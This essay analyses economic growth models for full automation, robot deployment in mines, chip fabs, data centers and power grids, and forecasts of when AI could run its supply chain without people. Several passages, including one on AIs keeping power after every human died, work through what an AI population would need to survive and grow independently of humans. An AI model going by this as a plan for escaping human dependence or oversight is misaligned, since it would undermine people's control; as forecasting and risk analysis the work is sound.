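With made-up values of 0.5 for a, 0.1 for d and 0.7 for c, the growth rate g is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69/g, or about 1.2 years.

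The real model has 398 industries, so a, d and c become tables (A, D and C) and output becomes a list, x, with one entry per industry:

(I − A − D)x = gCx

I is the identity matrix, which takes the place of the 1 in the simpler formula. Solving the equation gives the highest growth rate that all industries can sustain together and the mix of industries that achieves it. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1% today.

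Binder then replaces the workers by adding two more industries, robots and computing. A $30,000 robot that runs around the clock covers the hours of about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, so replacing a dollar of yearly manual wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. Every job, manual or not, also needs computing. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion operations a second could match a human brain. By that estimate, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, replaces about 130 workers, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 5 cents' worth of data center.

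The model does not specify the robot's design, so two arms on wheels with the same price and inputs as a humanoid would give the same growth rate. Binder builds the robot's list of inputs from 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, and assumes that the robot factory resembles a car factory.

The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

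| How hard the equipment works | Free labor | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (0.82) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

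Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. The results don't seem to depend on anything specific to the US. A coarser version of the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries averages 0.54, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data look unreliable. Germany is the slowest, at 0.39.

### How much expensive robots would slow growth

At expected costs, paying for robots and computing barely slows growth, adding about five weeks to the doubling time at current hours. At ten times those costs, the growth rate falls by about two-fifths, and doubling takes just over two years instead of 1.2.

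In the August 2026 essay, however, Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate. The two versions vary nearly the same things. Part 1 multiplies both the price of the robot's body and the computing needed to replace each worker by ten, while the essay refers to the cost of robots and chips together and gives no growth rate for the tenfold case. The most likely explanation is that the two versions use different standards for what counts as significant. Physical output now takes decades to double, so doubling in either one year or two would be extremely fast. Within the model, though, the effect is large. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would grow more than 300-fold in ten years, while one that doubled every 2.1 years would grow about 27-fold.

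Neither version raises the price of robots alone, but Part 1 allows a rough estimate of the effect. In the fast-growing economy, making robots accounts for 1.4% of output and data centers for 0.5%, so robots make up almost three-quarters of the combined cost. If they cause the same share of the slowdown, robots at $300,000 each would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.9 years.

Other assumptions matter more than the expected cost of robots. Here Binder adds them one at a time, with equipment running around the clock.

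| Added to the model | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install things | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The energy source also changes the growth forecast. Before accounting for construction delays and consumption, an all-electric economy running on solar panels and four-hour batteries at 2030 prices would grow at 0.45 a year, compared with 0.79 with today's energy mix. This drop is larger than the entire reduction in growth from replacing workers, and the true drop is probably larger still, because four hours of storage wouldn't power a solar grid through the night.

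### Getting there from today's economy

These growth rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Binder estimates how long it would take to get there in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, first with a simple formula. Investors put a share i of today's yearly output, Y, into factories that need no workers, and those factories reinvest everything they make. Their capital, K, grows at

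dK/dt = gK + iY

Starting from nothing, after t years it reaches

K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new factories produce as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, they need capital of kY. Setting K equal to kY and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/i)

Suppose g is 0.6, k is 3 and investors commit 13% of output, about the share the US now spends on structures, equipment and housing. Then gk/i is 1.8/0.13, or 13.8. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 2.7, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 4.5 years, close to Binder's answer of about five. The table repeats the calculation for smaller investments and for the slower growth rate that goes with tenfold costs.

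| Share of output invested | Doubling time if g = 0.6 | Doubling time if g = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 5% | 6.0 years | 9.2 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 14 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 21 years |

Cutting the investment by more than 99% only about triples the wait, because the new factories soon finance most of their own growth. The formula is optimistic in one way, since it treats all output as convertible into machines, while an economy that mostly sells haircuts, meals and apartments can't suddenly deliver that many machine tools.

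Binder's fuller model deals with this by tracking 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it has, while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. It measures progress by energy output, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build.

| Years until energy output reaches | 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
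| Robots and computing at expected cost, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same costs, around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Same, with a half-year building delay and half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 | |

Energy output doubles in about four years in the more realistic cases, then doubles again in about two more. The first doubling is slow because the economy has to build up its machinery and metals industries before it can build much else. Converting old buildings and equipment would save at most a few months, since people still use most of them and houses are poorly suited to factory work.

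In the around-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder notes that the early numbers roughly match Epoch AI's estimates of how many humanoids factories could make. The need for robots barely slows growth in the model because they cost little compared with the capital already in place. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, or just over 1% of the roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment that the US economy starts with.

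The dollar total, however, doesn't show whether there would be enough parts. Denain and Rivière's basic humanoid has four cycloidal reducers, so 20 million robots would need 80 million reducers, which would take 40 years to make at the current rate. The model can't represent such a shortage because it groups these gearboxes with other machinery. The robot's shape could matter here, since a design with fewer joints would allow more robots to be built from the same supply of reducers.

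### Production designed without people

So far, the robots work the same way as the people they replaced. Later in the series, Binder lets production methods change, but only to ones that use technology that exists or once existed.

The most certain gain comes from no longer buying things that companies need only because they employ people, such as offices, payroll systems, lunches and truck cabs. With the fastest construction times demonstrated, this raises the growth rate from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year and shortens the doubling time to about nine and a half months. Most of the savings come from office space and administration, so they depend little on the kind of robot. Humanoids wouldn't need a human resources department either, though they would still need cabs to drive trucks.

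Three further changes are less certain:

- AI could run every plant more like the best ones. The top tenth of plants in a typical industry get at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average, but only about a third of that gap looks closable.
- Factories could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.
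- Companies could go back to methods that use more labor and less equipment, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of a worker's wage.

All four changes together give a growth rate of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year, which means doubling about every six months. Binder's overall range is one to two a year, or doubling every four to eight months.

The return to labor-intensive methods complicates the claim that robots are a minor expense. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill that employed fifty people. A modern one employs five but needs far more machinery. The older kind might suit a fast-growing economy better, but it would need ten times as many robots, so their price, speed and reliability would matter more than they do in Part 1.

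### Chips, consumers and full automation

Some readers of the series doubt that makers of advanced chips could double their output every year with today's technology. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's capital to be the bottleneck, even with pessimistic costs, and that expanding the industry could make up for long lead times. Binder also admitted to not having studied the question in detail and said that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in the data. The reply is reasonable for an economy that has already settled into its fastest-growing mix, but less convincing for the first few years, when a shortage of one specialized machine could hold up a chip factory however little that machine cost.

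The amount of computing needed to do each worker's job is even more uncertain. The plausible range around the brain estimate spans four orders of magnitude, and Part 1 tests only a tenfold increase. At the rental price Binder uses, $2.50 an hour for each of a server's eight chips, an hour of humanlike work costs about 67 cents. The leading language model in Playground's robot tests would cost about $240 an hour, or about 360 times as much, even if it succeeded nine times in ten. The gap should shrink, because prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly and customers pay for more than the hardware when they use a model.

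Growth would be much slower if computing costs stayed high. In Part 1, the doubling time rises almost linearly with the cost of robots and computing. If that pattern continued, and computing caused a quarter of the increase, a hundredfold rise in computing costs would add about two and a half years to the doubling time, and a thousandfold rise would add about 25. Binder agrees that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, but doesn't expect them to last.

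Another objection is that people wouldn't want so many goods. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people. Even if people consumed 80% of output, energy production would double in under six years, assuming equipment ran around the clock and there were no construction delays.

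Competition might also keep investment high. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will be more than twice as productive after two years. That gives rivals a plausible reason to keep building, but it is a weaker guide to what voters would accept, especially in the early years, when Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

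The assumption of full automation matters most. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about the series, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder partly concedes it. Part 1 describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation won't happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics." In the January version of their paper, for instance, Jones and Tonetti found that output in 2040 would be only 4% higher than if growth didn't accelerate at all, and gave weak links as a key reason.

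In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder defends the assumption. Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already have learned real-time control, spatial reasoning and a good deal of unwritten know-how, which make up much of the skill needed to run a machine. Growth could also continue for a long time even if people still had to do one task in 20. These are good arguments that near-full automation would be enough for rapid growth, but they don't show when that automation will arrive.

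### Where human shape enters the models

In Binder's model, a robot's shape can affect growth only through its cost. The rough method that gave 1.9 years for a $300,000 robot also works for other prices, with equipment running at current hours.

| Price of a robot that works as fast as a person | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.20 years |
| $30,000 | 1.24 years |
| $100,000 | 1.40 years |
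| $300,000 | 1.87 years |

If leaving off the legs cut the price from $30,000 to $15,000, the economy would double about 13 days sooner. A $30,000 robot that worked at half a person's speed would count as a $60,000 one, which would add less than a month to the doubling time. Differences like these would matter a great deal to a company choosing between two robots, but they hardly change the forecast.

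The date when automation begins matters far more than the difference in doubling time. Suppose humanoids could fill the remaining jobs a year before anyone had redesigned workplaces for cheaper machines. The cheaper machines would gain 13 days with each doubling, so they would need about 28 doublings to make up for the lost year, and the economy would reach the planet's physical limits before then. The delay would count against humanoids instead if arms and wheeled robots were ready first and companies waited for humanoids.

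Binder's model starts after machines have taken over every job, so it can't be used to predict which kind of robot will be ready first or to determine whether AI would need humanoids to become self-sufficient. The robots that climb ladders and crawl under pipes might be a tiny part of the 1.4% of output that goes into making robots. Leaving them out of the model would then barely change the growth rate, even if AI couldn't survive without them.

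## Running the AI supply chain without people

Identifying the robots AI would need requires tracing its supply chain from the mine to the workshop that repairs the robots. Machines already do much of the routine carrying and processing, while people do most of the building and repairs.

### Mines and refineries

Driverless haul trucks are specialized machines that have replaced drivers at some very remote sites. Komatsu introduced the first commercial system in 2008, according to Mining Connection, and has now put its 1,000th giant driverless truck into service. In July 2025 China had 2,090 driverless haul trucks, Australia 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208, according to GlobalData figures published by Mining Technology. Getting from the first commercial system to a few thousand trucks took 17 years, which is about the pace Lee would expect. But China's fleet nearly quadrupled in a year, from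 562 trucks in 2024.

Mines are also automating drilling. Pitts reports in the mining publication Skillings that Rio Tinto runs 40 autonomous drills alongside more than 130 autonomous trucks in Australia's Pilbara region. A Chinese coal mine has 100 electric trucks with no cab, so nobody could drive them even in an emergency.

People still work around these machines. Pitts describes six driverless trucks that moved from day shifts to night shifts at a gold mining project, where they have to avoid maintenance crews, light vehicles and equipment that people operate. The maintenance crews will probably be the hardest to replace. A haul truck's tire can weigh several tons, so changing one takes a lifting machine, whatever shape of robot guides it. A tracked robot with arms could probably replace a worn conveyor roller. Clearing a jammed crusher may mean climbing in among broken rock, which might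 suit a human-like body or a small machine on a cable. Chile's 208 trucks therefore don't show that Lee is wrong to say somebody has to be at the Chilean mine.

Refining involves less carrying, because most material flows through pipes, furnaces and tanks. People take samples, clear blockages and fix leaks. Mobile manipulators could do much of this at ground level, but refineries have many ladders and raised walkways, where legs would be useful.

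### Chip factories

Chip factories automated wafer transport long ago. Vehicles hanging from ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, where robot arms load them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* describes newer robots joining these fixed ones, including mobile robots, arms that work beside people, and humanoids.

People still do most preventive maintenance: inspecting, replacing and recalibrating parts before they fail. *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, Shim's summary of an April 2026 paper from the industry association SEMI, reports that more than 97% of the logistics for components isn't designed for robots. A person might therefore have to fetch and unpack a part even if a robot could install it. The summary also reports an average gap of over eight years between recognizing the need for standards and using them in factories.

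SEMI blames mismatched equipment, data formats and packaging rather than a lack of technology. It develops standards for the industry, so it has some reason to see the problem that way. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* makes the same argument but also says that robot maintenance is still limited to isolated pilot projects. Robots tested only in pilots may well have undiscovered faults.

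Chipmakers are now trying several kinds of body:

- Lam Research sells Dextro, an arm on a mobile base that cleans the chambers where machines etch wafers and replaces worn parts. Price (2024), in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*, notes that a human operator controls it.
- Boston Dynamics plans to put its four-legged Spot in GlobalFoundries' plants, according to The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026).
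- The same company's humanoid, Atlas, is going to a chip factory for the first time for real-world testing, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).

Boston Dynamics' Spot is likely to be used for inspection. A manager at the company told Semiconductor Engineering that robots doing the rounds leave maintenance teams more "wrench time", so people would still do the maintenance. Samsung aims to have robots do that too. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has formed an organization to put robots in its chip factories and that preventive maintenance will probably come first. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly working on common charging standards for mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*), which suggests that these rivals expect to use more than a few.

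Chip factories have flat, clean floors, so a mobile manipulator seems a better fit than a humanoid for most of this work. An arm built into the chip-making machine might be better still.

Robotic maintenance is one reason that replacing a chip factory's staff might be more profitable than Lee expects. Shim says that manual maintenance risks contaminating the equipment and exposing workers to hazardous materials, so robots could improve the chips as well as cut the wage bill. They could also get machines running again sooner. If maintenance kept a machine idle 10% of the time and robots halved that, the machine would produce about 5.6% more.

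### Servers and data centers

Machines place the small components on a server's circuit boards, but much of the final assembly involves fitting heavy modules, cooling hoses and cables. Flexible cables are among the hardest things for robots to handle, although CATL's humanoids already plug them into battery packs. An alternative is to eliminate the cables, and SoftBank has designed a cable-free server rack so that robots can install, remove and inspect servers, according to Robotics and Automation News. A fairly simple machine could then do work that would otherwise require dexterity.

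Construction has changed less. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) describes fleets of drilling robots that speed up work on concrete slabs. A specialized machine is ideal for drilling thousands of similar holes, but not for fitting pipes and pulling wires through a half-finished building. Most plumbers and heating workers have to climb ladders or scaffolds, so this installation work is probably the best case for humanoid robots anywhere in the supply chain. Shipping finished power rooms and cooling units from a factory would reduce the need for them.

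Some robots patrol working data centers, and others are starting to do repairs. Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* that four-legged robots guard some of the largest US sites. Google has tested robots for moving racks and managing hard drives, according to Data Center Dynamics. Meta is testing robots from three companies to swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026).

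Techstrong IT notes that Meta's robots still depend on human supervision. tbreak adds that they are slower than technicians, need time to recharge and have trouble with cables on the floor, and that people have to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of some workloads, but Meta has made no such forecast. Legs might help robots get past the floor cables, but so would moving the cables, and automatic doors cost less than robotic hands that can open ordinary ones.

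Hong and colleagues rank data center automation from Level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to Level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. At Level 2, robots do particular tasks while people supervise or control them remotely. Meta's trials are roughly at this level. At Level 3, robots do whole tasks with little supervision. Hong and colleagues put their prototypes between Levels 2 and 3, and expect the later levels to be easier once Level 2 works.

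Waymo's history suggests the opposite, since its last few errors took years to fix, but Waymo had to work on streets it couldn't change. A data center's owner can change the building and coordinate repairs with the software. Pulling one cable often disturbs nearby cables and causes new faults, so Hong and colleagues want the system to move work off nearby machines before a robot reaches in. Their robot also has a slim gripper that slides between cables and gently parts them, which a humanoid's hand would do poorly.

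### Power plants and grids

A power failure would disrupt AI sooner than any other failure in the supply chain. Data centers have backup generators, but most would run out of fuel within days without deliveries.

Building solar farms suits specialized machines because the work repeats the same few steps thousands of times on open ground. Giant robots helping to build solar power for Meta are an early example. Repairs are more varied. Drones can inspect a power line, but someone still has to replace a cracked insulator or lift a fallen wire, often after a storm. Two robot arms on a boom truck could plausibly do this where there is a road, but crews have to climb where there isn't one, and so would a robot. Power plants have the same mix of open floors, ladders and cramped spaces as refineries.

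AIs might not need the whole grid, though. If every human died, demand from homes and offices would end, and the AIs could abandon most local lines and concentrate on the power plants and lines that supplied their own operations. They could also build solar panels and batteries next to data centers. That would replace much of the climbing at scattered sites with repetitive work on flat ground, but they would have to keep the old system running while they built the new one.

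### Making and repairing robots

The scarce reducers go into actuators, which are by far the largest cost in a humanoid and have one of the least developed supplier bases, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

Hands could become the largest product of a self-sufficient robot population. According to a Geek+ engineer, leading robot hands last one or two months in a warehouse. If each pair lasted 45 days, a robot that worked for three years would need about 24 pairs. The robots would have to make far more hands than bodies, or use grippers that last longer.

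Fixing a broken robot shouldn't usually require a humanoid. Other robots can bring it to a workshop, where fixed arms can hold it at a convenient height and swap whole modules. Repairing a module is harder, but a robot without the skill to fix a worn gearbox could throw it away, as long as a factory kept making new ones.

The table gives rough judgments for the main jobs people still do. The rows on chip machines and servers draw on trials of robots doing the work, while the others are based mostly on what the jobs involve.

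| Work that people still do | Machines that seem to suit it | How soon AI would notice if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing mining equipment | Mobile manipulators and lifting machines, with a few jobs for human-like bodies | Months, while stocks last |
| Maintaining chip-making machines | Mobile manipulators or built-in arms | Weeks for chip output, years for the number of AIs |
| Swapping cables and server parts | Small specialized robots or mobile manipulators | Gradually |
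| Fitting pipes and wires in new buildings | Human-like bodies, unless the parts arrive assembled | When AI next needs a building |
| Repairing power lines and plants | Arms on trucks, plus climbing robots or human-like bodies | Hours to days |
| Repairing robots | Fixed arms in a workshop | Weeks |

Humanoid robots look most useful in construction and power repair. Both could be done with fewer of them, but only after some rebuilding.

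### A set of factories that can rebuild one another

A robot that could do every job in the table still couldn't copy itself, because making its parts also takes gear-cutting machines and chip factories. A humanoid that assembles another humanoid from delivered parts automates only the last step of production.

How impressive such copying is depends on which parts the robot is given. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a robot for which "reproduction" would be very simple, because it only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a harder case, a machine in a sea of spare parts. The machine picks up parts one at a time, keeps those its instructions call for and joins them into a duplicate, then copies the instructions into it. But it is still supplied with all the parts, and FANUC's robots,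 which assemble other robots, are in a similar position.

In a NASA study from the summer of 1980, whose report Freitas and Gilbreath edited, one team designed a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. The team identified the missing requirement as closure, the extent to which a system can supply all the materials, parts and assembly methods it needs. A system with 100% closure makes all its own parts. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed" with mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops, computers and solar panels. Together, these machines could build another seed in a year, though no single machine would reproduce itself.

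*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an earlier NASA group's calculation that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, while machinery that copied itself would take less than 20. It also describes the group's three steps toward a factory that could copy itself. Robots would first assemble robots from large modules, then from small parts such as gears and chips, and finally build the machines that make those parts. Today's robot factories are mostly at the first or second step.

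To check for closure, engineers list every part in the system and ask what makes it. Any missing machine goes on the list, along with its own parts, and the process starts again. If the system begins with N kinds of part and each kind requires r new kinds on average, the final number is

N(1 + r + r² + …) = N/(1 − r)

Suppose the list starts with 1,000 kinds of machine, and each kind adds an average of r new kinds needed to make it. The list ends at 2,000 kinds if r is 0.5 and at 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, it never ends. The world economy's list must be finite, since its machines already make all its other machines.

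NASA's team never completed the list for its own design. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Checking them all would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work, so the appendix argues only that closure is plausible. It proposes making nearly everything except electronics by plaster casting, metal vapor deposition, extrusion and laser cutting. A single casting robot would have to shape a mold every 30 seconds or so, all year.

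The team did calculate closure for raw materials, by working out how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every chemical element in a kilogram of its products.

| Mix of products | Number of elements | Soil for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Main nonfuel materials in US use in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

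All three could reach more than 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few percent took 10 to 1,000 times as much soil, so the team suggested importing that remainder from Earth as "vitamins". Using fewer elements helped a great deal. It would also help self-sufficient AI, even with richer ores and existing mines to draw on, because a robot that needs no rare metals has a shorter supply chain.

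AI without people couldn't import vitamins, the parts its factories can't make, but it could store them. Suppose a set of factories made 95% of everything in a copy of itself and had enough of the other 5% in a warehouse for 100 copies. If the number of factories doubled every year, the warehouse would be empty in less than seven years, and growth wouldn't slow before then.

Percentages of completeness by weight can also mislead. Electronics-making equipment was only about 7 tons of NASA's 100-ton seed. Without it, the seed would still have been 93% complete, but its copies would have had no computers. Seven tons looks far too low today, because the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, each weigh more than the entire seed.

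On Earth, AI would start with the factories that NASA's team was trying to shrink. Those factories can already make all of one another's parts, but only with people running them. They lack closure in labor, which would require machines to supply both the work and the know-how.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In Lee's thought experiment, the chip industry's workers vanish, and restarting their factories might take decades. The experiment is about tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but haven't written down. In the debate with Cotra, Lee describes thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Cotra replied that AI would already have trained on this work and could learn the rest by trial and error.

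TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has provided a partial test by building factories in Arizona. In 2023 it delayed mass production there from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reports that TSMC's chairman was considering flying people in from Taiwan. An American engineer at the plant told Rest of World about struggling with language barriers, long hours and a strict hierarchy.

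About 15 months after announcing the delay, TSMC had a better yield in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to Fortune (2024). Yield is the share of chips that work, so it is a good measure of the staff's competence. The plant was still beating expectations in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

That is much faster than Lee's decades, but TSMC had plenty of help that his thought experiment rules out. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went to Arizona on three-year postings, which TrendForce says are now ending. Engineers also have to keep learning with each new generation of chips. Sohail reports in *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* that Arizona engineers are training in Taiwan for the next two generations, before pilot production in 2028. Missing knowledge did not cause all of the delay. Fortune mentions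 trouble with safety and management, and TrendForce lists water, regulation and visas among the plant's difficulties.

Arizona therefore supports Cotra's first reply better than her second. If new engineers can learn the work in a few years beside experienced ones, an AI that watches the same work and helps with it could probably learn it too. But it would have to be there before the experts disappeared, and it might never see a fault that occurs once in ten years. Collier also pointed out that companies may have less incentive to train AI to do the work of the many suppliers further up the chain. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra suggests that AI companies could take over the parts of the chain that were slow to automate. That seems realistic for a maker of chip equipment but less so for hundreds of small firms that each make one chemical or valve.

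No matter how intelligent it was, an AI would learn slowly by trial and error in a chip factory. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips would get only about four rounds of experiments a year. It could try many settings in each round and catch some errors earlier by measuring unfinished wafers.

The AIs would also have some time before most of their chips failed. Suppose 10% of AI chips failed each year and the power stayed on. After five years and 20 rounds of experiments, 59% of the chips would still work. That would fall to 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty. If restarting the factories took five years, the AIs would probably survive. If it took as long as Lee fears, they would be trying to solve the hardest problems with about an eighth of their original computing power.

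### How many people AI needs

Cotra's preferred measure, the number of people AI still needs, would require a record of what people and robots do at each stage of the AI supply chain. A map published by Globaia could be a starting point. It covers 109 stages, the 213 links between them, and 32 chokepoints where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Adding the number of workers at each stage would bring it close to what Cotra wants.

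Estimating how many workers AI depends on requires two choices about whom to count, and each could change the total several times over. If AI uses 2% of the copper from a mine, it might need 2% of the miners or everyone required to keep the mine open. The estimate could also stop at the miners, though a full count would include some of the farmers who feed them.

Cotra's guess for today is tens of millions. The table starts from 30 million and assumes that the AI population stays the same size.

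| Share of the work that machines take over | People AI would still need |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee expects 95% to 99% automation, which would leave AI dependent on between 300,000 and 1.5 million people. If the AI population then grew tenfold and needed ten times the equipment, it would depend on between 3 and 15 million people at the same level of automation. A fall in the number of people AI needs would therefore be better evidence of growing independence than a rise in the number of robots.

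The number of people needed may also stop falling well above zero. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.4 people. If the supply chain had 10,000 sites and each needed one person on duty at all times, AI would need 44,000 people, however little each had to do. Getting below that would require some sites to run with nobody there.

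## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

In January 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. On that forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep growing in number for centuries. When Cotra and Lee later debated the question, their forecasts differed by decades. Lee's median forecast was fifty years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of it never happening.

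Most other forecasts cover only part of this. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, mainly predicts when AI will take over mental work. In its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They also put the chance of AI able to do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) defines that milestone by cognitive tasks alone, so AI could reach it while people still did all the digging and wiring.

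In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

The forecasting site Metaculus, which worked with Epoch AI on a series of robotics questions, collects forecasts of when robots will be able to do particular tasks. In June 2026, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of August 2030, from 19 forecasters. *Questions by exmateriae*, also on Metaculus, gives an estimate of August 2032, from 16 forecasters, for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own.

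| Forecaster | Milestone | When | What robots must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 | Every physical job AI depends on |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by about 2046, median about 2076 | Every physical job AI depends on |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Nearly all physical work, if "full" includes it |
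| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Nothing |
| Metaculus | Robots build a computer alone | August 2030 | One indoor job with standard parts |
| Metaculus | Robots build a small house alone | August 2032 | Many construction jobs on one site |

The Metaculus question about building a house is the more useful one, because construction is among the hardest parts of the AI supply chain to automate. But robots that could build a house in 2032 might still cost a million dollars each and need repairs every few days, like the prototype Lee imagines. Cotra and Lee are forecasting when robots will be doing all the necessary work, which could be many years after they first become able to do it.

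### Cotra's dates for AI production

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) expects AI to take over AI research before it takes over producing the chips, power and everything else it runs on. In April she thought AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years. It might reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy a year after that, in about 2031. By then AI could probably learn mining, chipmaking and robot control from far less data than it needs today. Reaching the same three milestones in production would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and making enough actuators for it.

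Adequacy in production comes before self-sufficiency, so Cotra's January forecast implies a better than even chance of adequacy by early 2036. It implies much less about supremacy, which comes later.

The dates forecast for AI doing research without people may already be too late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a METR investigation that found AI capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. METR thought AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would be late 2027, more than three years earlier than her April forecasts for research. The acceleration might also bring production forward, but by less, because people or machines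 would still have to build the robots.

### Four steps to self-sufficiency

For robots to make AI self-sufficient, AI must be able to control them and have the knowledge to do the work. The robots must be physically capable of the work, numerous enough, and deployed throughout the supply chain.

| Step | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| AI can control the bodies | Probably the main thing holding humanoids back | Wouldn't be surprised to see it within 10 years |
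| The bodies are good enough | Probably less of a problem than control | Hands, energy use, durability and repair costs all fall well short |
| There are enough of them | If output of good bodies keeps doubling, extrapolate the trend | 10 to 20 years from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots |
| They do the work everywhere | No more than a couple of years after AI is capable of it | People keep 1% to 5% of a typical job for a long time |

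Ten years is a short time to complete all four steps. If each step had the same chance of being complete by 2036, given that the earlier ones were, that chance would have to be about 84% for the chance of completing all four to reach 50%.

Robot control explains little of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, because Lee can imagine AI having the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Most of the gap seems to come from robot bodies. Lee's median forecast is fifty years, including 10 to 20 for mass production, which puts the first humanoid with all of a person's abilities about 30 to 40 years away. Medians don't subtract exactly, but this estimate is close enough for a comparison.

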